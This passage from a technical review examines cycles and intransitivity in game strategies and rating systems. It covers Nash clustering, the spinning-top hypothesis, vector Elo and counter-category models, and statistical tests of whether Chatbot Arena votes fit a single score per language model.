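The theoretical argument depends on the length of the game. Suppose two Go programs each use their first ten moves to encode their identity. The board has 361 points, so each of those moves has more than 256 legal options and can encode eight bits. Ten moves encode 80 bits, enough to distinguish 2^80 programs. The two programs then look up on a shared list which of them should win, and the one that should lose plays badly for the rest of the game. The list can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including a single cycle through all 2^80 programs.

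Czarnecki and colleagues prove that, in general, if each player can send n bits while either side can still win, then for any pattern of wins and losses among 2^n strategies, the game contains strategies that produce it. They estimate that the longest cycle in Go contains at least 2^1000 strategies.

Skilled play leaves fewer moves for signalling. If both programs play the last 50 moves perfectly, the result is settled before those moves begin, so only the earlier moves can carry signals. If they play the whole game perfectly, no moves can. In games like chess and Go, where nothing is hidden, two perfect players who swap colours always come out even, so perfect players can't form a cycle. The same reasoning applies to programs that are perfect at losing.

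This construction shows that cycles can exist, but not that they are common among players who are trying to win. It relies on strategies that identify themselves and then deliberately lose to certain opponents, which chess players don't do in practice. It also produces perfectly ordered sets of strategies as easily as cyclic ones. In games with simultaneous moves or hidden information, cycles need not shrink as skill increases. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, all three choices are at the same level.

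Li and colleagues' formal definition divides a game's strategies into layers so that every strategy beats all those in lower layers. Cycles can therefore occur only within a layer. The definition also requires the layers to grow to some maximum size and then shrink. A single layer containing every strategy meets this definition too, so the interesting properties are the number of layers and how their sizes vary.

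### Nash clustering

Czarnecki and colleagues introduced Nash clustering to recover such layers from a win-rate table. It uses the Nash equilibrium, which here means a mixture of players (a probability of sending each one into a match) that no opponent beats more than half the time. The procedure is:

1. Subtract 50% from every win rate, so that an even match counts as zero.
2. Find the equilibrium mixture. If there are several, take the one with the most even probabilities, known as the maximum-entropy equilibrium.
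3. Put every player with a nonzero probability into the first cluster.
4. Remove those players and repeat until nobody is left.

A pool of five players might contain a champion, a novice, and three players called rock, paper and scissors. The middle three beat each other in a cycle, each winning 60% of the time. The champion beats each of them 90% of the time, they each beat the novice 90% of the time, and the champion beats the novice 98.8% of the time, as additivity requires. The first equilibrium is to send the champion every time, because any other choice gives an opposing champion the advantage. With the champion removed, the equilibrium is to send rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each. Removing those three leaves only the novice. The clusters have one, three and one members, which is a small example of the spinning-top shape.

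In a pool with no majority cycles and no exact ties, every cluster has one member, however badly additivity fails, because one of the remaining players always beats all the others. Larger clusters therefore indicate majority cycles or ties, but cluster size is only a rough measure of either. A cycle with win rates of 51%, 51% and 90% gives a cluster of three, even though the equilibrium puts 95% of its probability on one player. Ties can produce a large cluster without any cycles, as they would among perfect chess players.

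Clusters can also miss cycles, because they don't exactly match the layers in the definition. Suppose a new player joins the pool and beats rock 60% of the time but loses to paper and to scissors 70% of the time. The new player scores 40% against an even mixture of the three, so it ends up in a lower cluster. But it beats rock, rock beats scissors, and scissors beats the new player, forming a cycle across two clusters.

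Both studies of human play therefore also count three-way cycles directly. They make a table A with a 1 wherever the row player usually beats the column player and a 0 everywhere else, and compute A × A × A. Each entry on the diagonal is the number of three-way cycles through that player. (The diagonal as a whole counts every cycle three times, once for each member.)

### Computer programs and training populations

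Czarnecki and colleagues applied Nash clustering to nine games and reported finding the spinning-top shape. Their published tables include Go, agents from DeepMind's StarCraft II program AlphaStar, Connect Four and small versions of other games.

The widths in these tables depend partly on which programs researchers chose or trained. A table with hundreds of middling programs and a handful of very strong ones has more chances to show cycles in the middle, whatever the game is like. The tables are good evidence that cycles occur among the kinds of programs tested, as in the earlier example of Zen and two AlphaGo variants, but weaker evidence about how a game's strategies are distributed as a whole.

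The shape matters for training game-playing agents. In the five-player pool, a learner that only tries to beat its latest version can cycle from rock to paper to scissors and back indefinitely, winning each time without improving overall. If it has to beat all three at once, it can only succeed by becoming the champion. Similarly, once the training population contains a whole layer of any size, a strategy that beats everyone in the population must come from a higher layer. A smaller population may be enough (two of the three would be here), but in a layer of hundreds there may always be some member that beats the few opponents a learner trains against. Czarnecki and colleagues tested different population sizes on the nine games and found that the size affected whether learning converged.

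Sanjaya and colleagues report a similar result for what they call fixed-memory fictitious play, in which a learner remembers only a limited number of strategies. Learning needed a relatively large population to converge, and the smallest workable size was related to how cyclic the strategies were.

Developers of large systems already train them against more than the latest opponent. According to Bertrand and colleagues, AlphaStar's developers found that plain self-play tended to make the program forget what it had learned, so they had it play against all the previous players in its league. Li and colleagues list OpenAI Five, which played Dota 2, among systems that play 80% of the time against the latest opponent and 20% against older ones.

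Li and colleagues' program, JiangJun, keeps a population of past versions of itself. It picks opponents by their probability in the population's Nash equilibrium and drops the version with the lowest probability when a new one arrives. JiangJun won 85% of games against a standard AlphaZero xiangqi program, which trains only against its latest version. They also trained an adversary to exploit each program. The adversary won 8.41% of its games against JiangJun and 25.53% against the standard program.

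They take these results as evidence that the population overcame the cycles. But JiangJun might simply be the better player, which would make it harder to exploit even in a game with no cycles. Training the same program for equally long with and without the population would distinguish the two explanations. Another of their measures is more relevant because it compares the new population with the old one when each plays its best mixture of players, so fixing one weakness while acquiring another doesn't count as progress. After an initial jump, the new population stayed ahead except at 13,000 and 14,000 training steps.

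### Human chess and xiangqi

Individual people rarely play each other often enough to fill a win-rate table, so both studies of human play group people into bins by rating range and treat each bin as a single player.

| | Chess | Xiangqi |
|---|---|---|
| Source of games | Lichess and FICS, two chess servers | PlayOK, a general gaming site |
| Games collected | Over 1 billion | Over 10,000 |
| Unit in the table | Rating bin | Rating bin |
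| Pairs of bins with no games | Filled in with Elo's prediction | Filled in with Elo's prediction |
| Measures | Nash clusters and three-way cycles | Nash clusters and three-way cycles |
| Reported result | Spinning top | Spinning top, with most cycles at average win rates of 40% to 60% |

For xiangqi, Li and colleagues scored a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. They averaged the scores for each pair of bins, with each bin playing both colours to cancel out the advantage of moving first. They then fitted a skewed bell curve to the sizes of the Nash clusters at each rating. The clusters were largest at middling ratings and smaller at higher and lower ones.

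Sanjaya and colleagues built the tables from samples of their much larger collection. They also report that players find it harder to gain rating points where cycles are common, and they cite forum threads by players stuck at around 1600. The link is plausible, since someone who learns to beat one style of play but starts losing to another will not move up. But Sanjaya and colleagues acknowledge that data on how individual players' ratings develop is typically unavailable, and they suggest following players over time as future work. Their evidence therefore links cycles to rating levels, and other things also change with rating, such as how much people study.

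### How much of the shape comes from the method

Grouping players by rating makes these results hard to interpret. A bin may contain hundreds of people with different styles. If some 1500-rated players do better against some 1550-rated players than their ratings predict, and others do worse, the effects largely cancel in the average. The average then mostly reflects the difference in rating, and ratings are calculated from match results. A genuine cycle between three bins would require, for example, that 1500-rated players as a group outscore 1550-rated players. This might happen if, say, an opening trap works at one level and not at the next. But binning should generally hide cycles between individuals, so finding many cycles between bins is a reason to suspect noise.

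Noise is largest relative to the true difference when bins are close together. If two bins are 20 points apart, the stronger one should win 52.9% of the time (leaving draws aside), and it takes about 2,400 games between them to have an 80% chance of establishing which is stronger. The Lichess database could supply that many games for common ratings, though the samples drawn from it may not. The xiangqi data could not, since 50 bins would give 1,225 pairs and an average of about eight games per pair.

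Random errors can also produce the tapering. Suppose the bins are 50 points apart, each pair plays 21 games, and Elo's formula is exactly right, so that there are no true cycles. The number of false three-way cycles that a bin belongs to would then be, on average:

| Position of the bin | False cycles |
|---|---|
| Top or bottom | 0.22 |
| Second from the end | 0.37 |
| Third from the end | 0.53 |
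| Middle | 0.65 |

False cycles occur among bins with similar ratings. The top bin has such neighbours only below it, so it should be in fewer false cycles than a middle bin, which has close neighbours on both sides. This difference fades within a few bins of the top, so it can't explain a gradual narrowing over the whole scale.

The more missing pairs the researchers fill in with Elo's predictions, the more transitive the ends of the rating scale are likely to look. Few people have very high or very low ratings, so the empty pairs are likely to involve those ends. Elo's prediction always favours the higher bin, so a filled pair can never be the upset that a cycle needs. Pairs with only a few games have the opposite effect because their results are noisier. Sanjaya and colleagues mention a different problem, which is that Lichess uses Glicko-2 ratings, whose prediction formula differs slightly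 from Elo's. The formula that Li and colleagues print is also wrong, though this may only be a misprint. It uses half the width of each bin instead of the midpoint, so if all bins had the same width, it would predict an even result for every filled pair.

Li and colleagues plot cycles against win rates, but a bin's win rate itself limits how many three-way cycles the bin can belong to, because each cycle must include one bin that it beats and one that beats it. If there are 101 bins, a bin that beats 50 others and loses to 50 can belong to at most 50 × 50 = 2,500 cycles. A bin that beats 95 and loses to 5 can belong to at most 475, and an unbeaten bin can't belong to any. If every result were a coin flip, about half of these possible cycles would occur, and the plot would still peak in the middle.

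The simulated baseline described earlier would help show how much of the profile comes from noise, if the researchers filled the same gaps in the simulated tables. Li and colleagues interpret their counts without such a comparison.

They also give an example that doesn't depend on binning. Three versions of the AlphaZero xiangqi program, saved at different points in training, played at least 100 games per pair. The first beat the second 62% of the time, the second beat the third 54% of the time, and the third beat the first 63% of the time. (The text names the second program as the winner of the last matchup, which must be a slip, since the first has already beaten it.) With 100 games, the 54% is less than one standard error from even, so the cycle is uncertain. Confirming the second program's advantage over the third would take about 1,200 games.

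The failure of additivity is much clearer. The log-odds around the triangle add up to 1.18, with a standard error of about 0.35, whereas Bradley-Terry requires zero. Chance alone would rarely produce a sum that far from zero in one trio, although the result would be less surprising if Li and colleagues picked the trio from many because it appeared to cycle.

### Is this compatible with games being mostly transitive?

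Bertrand and colleagues' claim that real games are transitive but not additive rests on a different measure from the spinning-top hypothesis, even though they used many of the same tables. In the five-player pool, three players form a majority cycle, so the middle cluster has three members. The cyclic share is only 1%, because the cycle's 60% win rates give small advantages compared with the gaps between the champion, the middle players and the novice. The largest disc orders the players from champion to novice, with the middle three tied, and a second disc represents their cycle. This game is transitive by Bertrand and colleagues' definition.

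The two chess studies also used data from different parts of the rating scale. Bertrand and colleagues used Lichess games in which a player rated 2400 or more met one rated 2200 or more. The spinning-top hypothesis predicts few cycles among players this strong, so an ordered pattern in these games is weak evidence about players rated 1500. Bertrand and colleagues also analysed individual players, while Sanjaya and colleagues grouped players into rating bins.

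There would be a conflict if the cyclic component were large enough among mid-level players to change many predictions. Cluster sizes and cycle counts can't show this, because a cycle in which each player beats the next 51% of the time counts as much as one in which each wins 90% of the time.

The evidence for cycles is thus stronger for computer programs than for people. Some programs have specific weaknesses that particular opponents exploit, and researchers can have them play each other as often as they like. For human chess and xiangqi, the published shape is what the hypothesis predicts, but noise and the treatment of missing pairs could produce part of it. A more direct test would take individual players rated around 1500 who have met many times and check whether the cycles in one half of their games reappear in the other.

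## When extra dimensions predict matches better than Elo

A richer model can describe real matchup effects that Elo misses, but Elo may still predict better if there are too few matches to estimate those effects. Tang and colleagues studied this trade-off on eight sets of match records: Renju, chess, Go, Scrabble, professional tennis, StarCraft, the card game Hearthstone, and votes on Chatbot Arena. The "players" are 27 types of deck in Hearthstone, 129 language models on Chatbot Arena, and people in the other six datasets.

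### Testing Bradley-Terry on eight datasets

Tang and colleagues report that Bradley-Terry fails on all eight. They split the games at random into two halves and use a likelihood-ratio test to compare two models fitted to the second half. One is plain Bradley-Terry, and the other adds two inputs per game, calculated from the first half. If Bradley-Terry is right, the extra inputs can help only by chance, and twice the improvement in total log loss follows a known distribution. An improvement much larger than that distribution predicts is evidence against Bradley-Terry. All eight p-values were 0.001 or lower.

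For the six human datasets, the extra inputs were the two players' scores from the first half. With exact fits, these inputs should be useless in any game, even rock-paper-scissors. Plain Bradley-Terry can already reproduce anything that depends on the difference between the scores, and their sum can't favour either player because it is the same for both and the test randomises which player comes first. With these inputs, the test failed to reject Bradley-Terry on four datasets with many games per player, including Blotto, which is plainly cyclic. The rejections on the human datasets may therefore come from imperfect fits. If the second-half scores stop short of their best values, the first-half scores can improve them even when Bradley-Terry is exactly right.

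For Hearthstone and Chatbot Arena, the extra inputs were products of disc ratings (u_i v_j and u_j v_i) from the first half. Single scores can't reproduce these, so the rejections there are more convincing.

Better evidence on the human games comes from a variant that uses each player's running Elo rating just before the match. With the larger of two step sizes, it rejects a fixed Bradley-Terry model on every dataset. With the smaller one, it doesn't do so for Renju (p = 0.23) or StarCraft (p = 0.12). A running rating adds information mainly when results drift over time, so this variant mostly detects changing skill. (Its Hearthstone result is not believable. The statistic implies an improvement of 0.56 per game, when a coin toss loses only 0.69. The records come from a table of deck matchups, so the order of the games is probably artificial and gives away the results.)

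None of these rejections shows that cycles exist. Fixed scores also fail if players improve, or if the log-odds are not additive, even if the players have a clear order. The disc inputs can't separate cycles from failed additivity either, because one disc can describe ordered games that Elo can't. With millions of games, a test will also detect failures too small to matter for any forecast. Tang and colleagues point out that transitivity is hard to test directly because most pairs of players in such data have never met.

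### Which ratings predicted best

Tang and colleagues then ran five rating systems through each dataset. Each system forecasts a match, sees the result and updates, so it never predicts a game it has already learned from. (They did choose the step sizes and other settings in hindsight.) The vector model, called vector Elo here, is a sum of four discs, which gives each player eight numbers and no separate Elo score. The pairwise method uses only the two players' record against each other, plus an imaginary five wins each. The table shows the average log loss per game, where a coin toss scores 0.6931:

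| Dataset | Games per player | Elo | Glicko | TrueSkill | Vector Elo | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft | 39 | 0.5713 | 0.5689 | 0.5828 | 0.5832 | 0.6753 |
| Renju | 50 | 0.6039 | 0.6100 | 0.5995 | 0.6109 | 0.6688 |
| Tennis | 53 | 0.6242 | 0.6232 | 0.6209 | 0.6365 | 0.6820 |
| Go | 60 | 0.6443 | 0.6375 | 0.6321 | 0.6372 | – |
| Chess | 125 | 0.6391 | 0.6349 | 0.6308 | 0.6387 | – |
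| Scrabble | 201 | 0.6730 | 0.6766 | 0.6756 | 0.6787 | 0.6894 |
| Hearthstone | 4,626 | 0.6898 | 0.6893 | 0.6894 | 0.6847 | 0.6853 |
| Chatbot Arena | 23,157 | 0.6607 | 0.6602 | 0.6611 | 0.6611 | 0.6619 |

Vector Elo has the best result only on Hearthstone. Elo predicts matches between these decks only slightly better than a coin toss. Vector Elo's improvement over a coin toss is two and a half times as large as Elo's, although its absolute gain over Elo is small. The simple pairwise record does almost as well as vector Elo. On tennis, vector Elo does worse than Elo by 0.0123, more than twice its gain on Hearthstone.

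Tang and colleagues count chess and Go among the datasets where Elo-like systems win. This is true of TrueSkill but not of plain Elo, which vector Elo beats in both games, clearly so in Go. TrueSkill gives each player a single skill estimate, but it tracks how uncertain that estimate is, so it can adjust newcomers' ratings quickly and established players' ratings slowly. For large pools of people, this seems to improve predictions more than modelling matchups does.

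### The cost of learning more numbers

Tang and colleagues explain the results by splitting the total loss into two parts:

total loss = loss of the best fixed parameters in hindsight + regret.

The hindsight loss measures how badly the model fits with ideal settings. Regret is the extra loss from learning those settings one game at a time. Giving each player more numbers reduces the hindsight loss but usually increases the regret. Regret per game falls as games accumulate.

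The rule of thumb from the baseball comparison is that estimating p parameters from N games adds about p/(2N) to the prediction loss per game. If each player has d numbers and plays g games, this equals d/g, because every game involves two players. With Renju's 50 games per player, the added loss is about 0.02 for Elo and 0.16 for eight numbers per player. With Hearthstone's 4,626, it is 0.0002 and 0.0017, so modeling a matchup pattern that reduces loss by 0.005 per game easily outweighs the added loss. On Renju, vector Elo's loss was only 0.007 higher than Elo's, probably because small starting values and shrinking step sizes kept its vectors from fitting much noise.

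To test this explanation, Tang and colleagues simulated 100,000 games between randomly chosen players, first with 1,000 players (200 games each) and then with 100 (2,000 games each). With 1,000 players, Elo did well and the richer models had very large regret. With 100 players, vector Elo and the pairwise method could overtake Elo when they fitted the win-rate table better. Every simulated table had a strict order, so these gains did not depend on cycles. In another version, where win rates changed over time and players met only opponents with similar ratings, Elo still did reasonably well but vector Elo got much worse.

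The same pattern appears with win-rate tables from AlphaStar agents and Blotto strategies. Tang and colleagues generated two datasets from each table, one with ten times as many games as the other, and found that the amount of data mattered most. They consider data sparse below roughly 2,000 games per player, although the chess and Go results show that this is not a strict limit.

Vector Elo also predicted matches better than Elo among 480 very active Go players and in a pool of active players of eight chess variants. The chess result may have another explanation, because if two players mostly meet in one variant, a difference in skill at that variant looks like a matchup effect, as in the earlier example of tennis players who favour different surfaces.

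### How much of the problem is the fitting method?

The comparison may put extra dimensions at an unnecessary disadvantage. Vector Elo has to learn even an ordinary ranking from products of coordinates that start at random values between 0 and 0.1. For the same step size, the first result therefore moves a forecast only about 1/37 as far as it would under Elo. A larger step size can compensate, but it also makes later updates noisier. The comparison also omits multidimensional Elo, which keeps a separate score and adds vectors for the matchups. That system would start out predicting almost exactly like Elo, so it is the more natural candidate for sparse data.

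*A Practical Guide to the Multi-Dimensional Elo Rating System* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, attributes poor forecasts to feedback loops. Each player's update is proportional to the length of the opponent's vector, so short vectors can keep shrinking and long ones can grow without limit. In one example, a player wins 60% of the time, but with a step size of 0.9 both players' vectors shrink towards zero and the forecast drifts to 50%. The paper proposes dividing each update by the combined length of the two vectors.

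The shrinkage is unlikely to explain much of the loss table. By the preprint's formula, a step size of 0.1 causes it only if the favourite wins less than about 51.3% of the time, and Tang and colleagues reduced their step sizes as games accumulated. The preprint tests its remedy on three simulated players and acknowledges that vector ratings need more data than Elo in any case.

StarCraft best illustrates how much the method matters. Lee and Chen fit the whole win-rate table at once under a cap on its size. Their method correctly predicted 76.6% of held-out StarCraft II results, against 71.3% for Bradley-Terry. On tennis, it got 65.2% and Bradley-Terry 65.8%. Unlike vector Elo, their method can go over the data repeatedly, and a validation set determines how much matchup structure it allows.

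However, Lee and Chen split the matches at random, as in the baseball study, so their model could learn from matches played after the ones it had to predict. They acknowledge that the model ignores time. Their figures therefore measure how well it predicts missing results from the period it was trained on, whereas a rating system has to predict future matches.

They also report that 70% of StarCraft triples violate stochastic transitivity in the fitted table. Their definition counts a triple with a clear order as a violation if the best player beats the worst less often than strong stochastic transitivity requires. A table of independent random numbers would violate it in 75% of triples. Only 1.9% of the pairs in the training data had ever met, so the 70% mostly describes the model's predictions for pairs that had never played each other.

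### Why Chatbot Arena shows no gain

Chatbot Arena has far more games per player than Hearthstone and about the same number per pair, roughly 180 on average. If matchups mattered as much between language models as between decks, vector Elo should have predicted results better than Elo. But the two are nearly level, at 0.6611 for vector Elo and 0.6607 for Elo.

Having to learn the parameters can't explain this, since eight numbers per model should add only about 0.0003 to the loss per vote. Tang and colleagues also found that the two rating models have almost the same hindsight loss. That is stronger evidence than the online result, because a hindsight fit is scored on the same votes it was fitted to, which tends to exaggerate the benefit of extra parameters.

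Bradley-Terry still fails the test on Arena, but the disc inputs improved log loss by only about 0.00001 per vote, judging by the reported p-value of 0.001. The printed test statistic of 73.1 would imply an improvement of 0.00005, but also a p-value far below 0.001. For comparison, under the one-eighth rule from the section on the cyclic component, accounting for a typical matchup effect of 0.1 in log-odds, enough to turn an even matchup into a 52.5% chance of winning, would improve log loss by about 0.001 per vote.

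This suggests that, averaged over all voters and prompts, one number per model captures nearly all the information about which models beat which. It doesn't rule out larger effects that depend on the prompt or the voter, because vector Elo uses only which two models met and which one won.

### Good forecasts with the wrong order

When pairs meet at random, the system with the better forecasts usually also picks the right favourite more often, according to the simulations by Tang and colleagues. But they warn against trusting Elo's order blindly, since an uneven schedule can distort it, as in the earlier four-player example. In their own example, five strongly transitive players have the true order A, B, C, D, E, and only four pairs ever play:

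| Matchup | Win rate of the first player |
|---|---|
| A against B | 99% |
| B against D | 70% |
| D against E | 51% |
| C against E | 99% |

Elo rates C about 640 points above B, although B would beat C 60% of the time. Confidence intervals don't reveal this error. With 10,000 simulated games and the resampling method used for Chatbot Arena, the intervals for B and C were far apart, with C's above B's.

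Elo's forecasts are exactly right for all four pairs that play, so its log loss on these games would be as low as possible. But a low log loss is evidence only about the pairs that matchmaking produces, while a ranking also implies who would be favored in the other pairs.

### Counter categories

Some recent systems sort players into a few categories instead of giving them vectors, and learn which categories counter which. *Identifying and Clustering Counter Relationships of Team Compositions in PvP Games* (Lin, Shih and colleagues, 2024) introduced this approach to produce a summary that game designers could read. Each deck or team gets a Bradley-Terry rating and one of M categories, and an M × M table stores how much to adjust the forecast for each pair of categories. For N teams, this takes on the order of N + M² numbers instead of N².

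The original version trains neural networks on a fixed dataset. Lin and Wu (2025), in *Online Learning of Counter Categories and Ratings in PvP Games*, replace them with updates after each match, in a system called Elo-RCC. Each player starts with equal probabilities of belonging to every category. After a match, the system:

1. updates both ratings by the usual Elo rule;
2. draws a category for each player from that player's probabilities, and moves the table entry for those two categories towards the surprise, S − E;
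3. updates each player's own record of surprises against the opponent's category;
4. finds the category whose row in the table best matches that record, and makes it more probable for that player.

To forecast a match, the system takes each player's most probable category and adds the table entry for that pair to Elo's win probability. In the 70% rock-paper-scissors game, Elo forecasts 50% and the table adds or subtracts 20 percentage points. The sum can exceed 100% for a strong favourite. Adjusting the log-odds instead would prevent this.

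Lin and Wu tested how often each system correctly identified the stronger side of a pair on held-out data. For Elo they used a very small K of 0.1:

| | Age of Empires II | Hearthstone |
|---|---|---|
| Items rated | 45 civilizations | 91 decks |
| Games per pair, roughly | 1,300 | 2,500 |
| Elo | 64.7% | 81.3% |
| Elo-RCC, 3 categories | 66.5% | 81.5% |
| Elo-RCC, 9 categories | 68.7% | 85.7% |
| Elo-RCC, 27 categories | 71.3% | 90.9% |
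| Elo-RCC, 81 categories | 75.0% | 94.4% |

The neural version with 81 categories does only slightly better, at 75.4% and 94.8%. With 81 categories for 45 civilizations, each civilization can have its own, and the system would then be close to a table of pairwise records. The smaller versions are therefore a better test of the idea. Three categories hardly help, while nine add about four percentage points in each game.

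These datasets are even denser than the Hearthstone data of Tang and colleagues, and the online method does poorly when data are scarce. Lin and Wu also used an artificial game with 1,140 teams, each built to belong to a rock, paper or scissors category. With about 175 games per team, Elo-RCC with 3, 9 or 27 categories scored 56.4%, the same as Elo. The neural version reached 79.7% with nine categories because it can learn from the elements in each team and so share information between teams.

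The comparison doesn't show whether categories are better than vectors. Multidimensional Elo scored only 51.0% on Age of Empires and 61.1% on Hearthstone, but with the step size, K, set to 16. Plain Elo also drops to 52.4% and 74.9% at that setting, so much of the deficit may come from the step size. All the systems also went through the training data 100 times, which a live rating system would not do.

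Elo-RCC's table doesn't affect its ratings, which are the same as plain Elo's. The ratings therefore still depend on who plays whom, and the table has to correct for their errors as well as for real counters. A different schedule could change the categories even if the win probabilities in every matchup stayed the same. Okahara and colleagues criticise the model of Spearing and colleagues on similar grounds, arguing that a fitted Bradley-Terry model is a distorted baseline for measuring intransitivity.

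## Whether one score per model fits Chatbot Arena votes

Tang and colleagues predicted Chatbot Arena votes no better with eight numbers per model than with one. The votes could still differ from what a single score per model would predict, in ways too small to improve predictions, and there are enough votes to test for this.

### From votes to a leaderboard

A visitor to the site types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one of them or declares a tie. The site grew out of a research project at UC Berkeley, according to Arena, the company that it later became. The company was called LMArena until 28 January 2026, and researchers still call the votes Chatbot Arena data.

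The leaderboard gives each model a Bradley-Terry score. According to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025), the fit counts each win or loss as two matches with the same result, and each tie as one win and one loss. A tie therefore has the same total weight as a decisive vote and pulls the two models' scores closer together. The site then converts the scores to an Elo-like scale, which it anchored by fixing Mixtral-8x7B at 1,114.

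The code that LMArena released in 2025 also computes confidence intervals, using a formula instead of refitting the model to many resampled sets of votes. In its example, which uses votes released that July, Gemini 2.5 Pro leads with 1,124 points (95% interval 1,118 to 1,131). An earlier preview of the same model is second with 1,098, and its interval is wider (1,082 to 1,114) because it has fewer votes. The 26-point gap corresponds to a 54% win rate for the leader. These intervals measure how precisely the votes determine the scores, so a narrow interval is not evidence that one score per model fits the votes.

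The code also gives more weight to models with few battles. If additivity fails, this weighting can shift the scores, just as a change of schedule can.

The other is style control, which adds features of the two answers, such as their length, to the Bradley-Terry formula. A model then gets less credit for wins that come from voters liking long answers. But each model still has one score, so style control can't represent a cycle. A general preference for a certain style doesn't create a cycle either. If every model always wrote in its own fixed style, the advantage of one style over another would be a difference between two numbers, which ordinary scores could include. Xing likewise points out that a preference for concise answers or familiar formats can change the ranking without breaking additivity.

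Chatbot Arena's first leaderboard, in 2023, used online Elo, whose ratings depend on the order of the votes. *Elo Uncovered* (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, 2023) simulated 1,000 results between two models and replayed them in different orders. When one model won only 51% of the time, a single ordering often ranked the weaker model first, especially when K, which scales each rating update, was large. Averaging over at least 100 orderings made the ratings much more stable. A batch Bradley-Terry fit uses all the votes at once, so its ratings don't depend on their order.

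Boubdir and colleagues also conclude that transitivity is not guaranteed, but their experiments can't show a cycle. In the simulations, A plays B and B plays C, but A never plays C. In one scenario, A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 51% of the time. With K set to 1, Elo rated C 19 points above B on average. B's losses to A lowered its rating, but C's rating fell more slowly because C played only B, and the ratings had not yet settled. With K set to 16, the average order was correct. Their human votes cover three pairs among four models. These pairs form a chain with no loops, so one score per model can fit the votes exactly.

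### Testing the votes against a single score

Xing's July 2026 preprint tests the assumption on a public set of 57,477 battles between 64 models. Xing dropped the ties, which were 31% of the battles, kept only pairs with at least 100 decisive votes, and took the largest group of models that these pairs connected. This left 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes. The 74 pairs are about 15% of the 496 that 32 models can form. The scores of 32 models have 31 independent differences, so the 74 pairs contain 43 independent loops in which additivity could fail.

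The cyclic share was 4.2%, compared with an average of 2.5% in the simulations described earlier, where noise was the only source of cycles. Only one simulation in twenty exceeded 3.5%, and the p-value was 0.008. A likelihood-ratio test, which measures how much better the votes fit when every pair can have its own win rate, gave a p-value of 0.007. One fixed score per model is therefore an unlikely explanation of these votes.

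The result depends somewhat on which votes count:

| Treatment of ties | Pairs included | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | At least 50 decisive votes | 0.046 |
| Dropped | At least 100 decisive votes | 0.008 |
| Dropped | At least 200 decisive votes | 0.008 |
| Counted as half wins | Same pairs as the main test | 0.06 |
| Counted as half wins | More pairs, some with few decisive votes | Not significant |

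The half-win version is closer to what the leaderboard does, so the evidence is weaker for the scores people see. Xing attributes the weaker evidence to dilution, because ties pull every matchup towards even. The simulation may also contribute. Votes vary less when ties count as half-wins, so if the simulated votes were all wins and losses, they would be too noisy and make the real cyclic share look less unusual.

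The treatment of ties also affects whether the log-odds are additive. If they are exactly additive among decisive votes, counting ties as half wins will usually make them slightly non-additive. Dropping ties will usually do the same if the log-odds are exactly additive with ties counted as half wins. The effect is small for close matchups but may be larger for lopsided ones, and the largest log-odds in Xing's data are about 1.8, a win rate of 86%.

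### A small misfit

Xing measures prediction error in bits per vote, where a 50/50 guess has an error of one bit. The best single scores give an error 0.0034 bits higher than a separate win rate for each pair. The one-eighth rule predicts a gap of 0.0038 bits. Part of the gap is noise, since separate win rates always fit the observed votes better. After a rough correction for noise, Xing estimates the real misfit at about 0.0013 bits per vote.

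In natural logarithms, that is 0.0009 per vote. By the one-eighth rule, this corresponds to a typical matchup effect of about 0.09 in log-odds, or 15 Elo points, which would move an even matchup to a 52% win rate. The estimate is imprecise, and the test results are also compatible with effects close to zero or as large as 0.12. Differences in overall strength are much larger, with typical log-odds between two models in the data of about 0.7, or a 67% win rate.

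Xing's rejection of single scores is compatible with Tang and colleagues' finding that extra dimensions did not improve forecasts. By the rule of thumb from the baseball comparison, estimating 43 additional parameters from 15,001 votes adds about 0.0014 to the log loss per vote, while capturing the real effects lowers it by only 0.0009. A model with a free parameter for every loop would be closer to the truth in principle but would predict new votes slightly worse than Bradley-Terry. Using fewer parameters would add less estimation error, but would improve predictions only if the effects followed a simple pattern.

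No single triangle of models stands out either. The largest circulation is about 3.0 standard errors from zero, which Xing considers unremarkable given the number of triangles. With 50 independent triangles, at least one result that extreme would occur by chance about one time in eight. The triangles with the largest circulations tend to involve closely related versions, such as Claude 2.1 and two releases of GPT-4, but Xing attaches no significance to this.

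There are too few votes to establish individual cycles of this size. Each pair averages about 200 votes, so the standard error of its log-odds is about 0.14, larger than the typical effect. If three independent effects of 0.09 add up around a triangle, the circulation is usually about 0.15. Detecting it with 80% probability would take more than 4,000 votes per pair. Xing pools the evidence from all 43 loops and can therefore detect a departure that no single triangle could show.

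The test therefore rejects one score per model but does not identify a majority cycle. A strict order could also produce a cyclic share above the noise level if a different curve related score gaps to win rates. As Xing acknowledges, the result is limited to the pairs that the platform chose to sample.

### Looking for majority cycles

Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair (2026), in *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback*, look at the order of the models more directly. They want to find the best model while spending as little as possible on generating answers. Their method requires only a Condorcet winner, a model that beats each of the others more than half the time. To justify this assumption, they examined several win-rate tables, including these five from Arena:

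| Sample | Condorcet winner | Models that break the order |
|---|---|---|
| Text votes, older models | GPT-4 | RWKV-4-Raven-14B, ChatGLM-6B, GPT4All-13B-snoozy |
| Text, 5 newer models | Llama 4 Maverick | None |
| Search | Perplexity Reasoning Pro | None |
| Vision | Gemini 2.5 Pro Exp | Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Text-to-image, 8 models | A (name withheld) | B, D, C (names withheld) |

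In each trio, the first model beats the second, the second beats the third, and the first fails to beat the third. In the vision and text-to-image trios, the third model beats the first in the observed votes, forming a majority cycle. For the older text sample, Gharat and colleagues use a definition that would also count a tie between the first and third models as a violation.

They take these violations as evidence that stronger assumptions about order fail in real data. But they report no vote counts, confidence intervals or significance tests for the tables, and noise could easily produce such violations. In the older text sample, they required only one comparison per pair. If three models are equally good, the observed majorities form a cycle a quarter of the time, ignoring ties, no matter how many votes each pair has.

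The text-to-image cycle is especially weak evidence. B beats D 52% of the time, D beats C 52%, and C beats B 51%. An 80% chance of distinguishing 52% from an even match requires about 4,900 votes, and 51% requires about 19,600. B, C, D and a fourth model, E, are all within two percentage points of even against one another. Four equally good models would show at least one cycle 62.5% of the time by chance, because only 24 of the 64 possible combinations of pairwise winners have no cycle.

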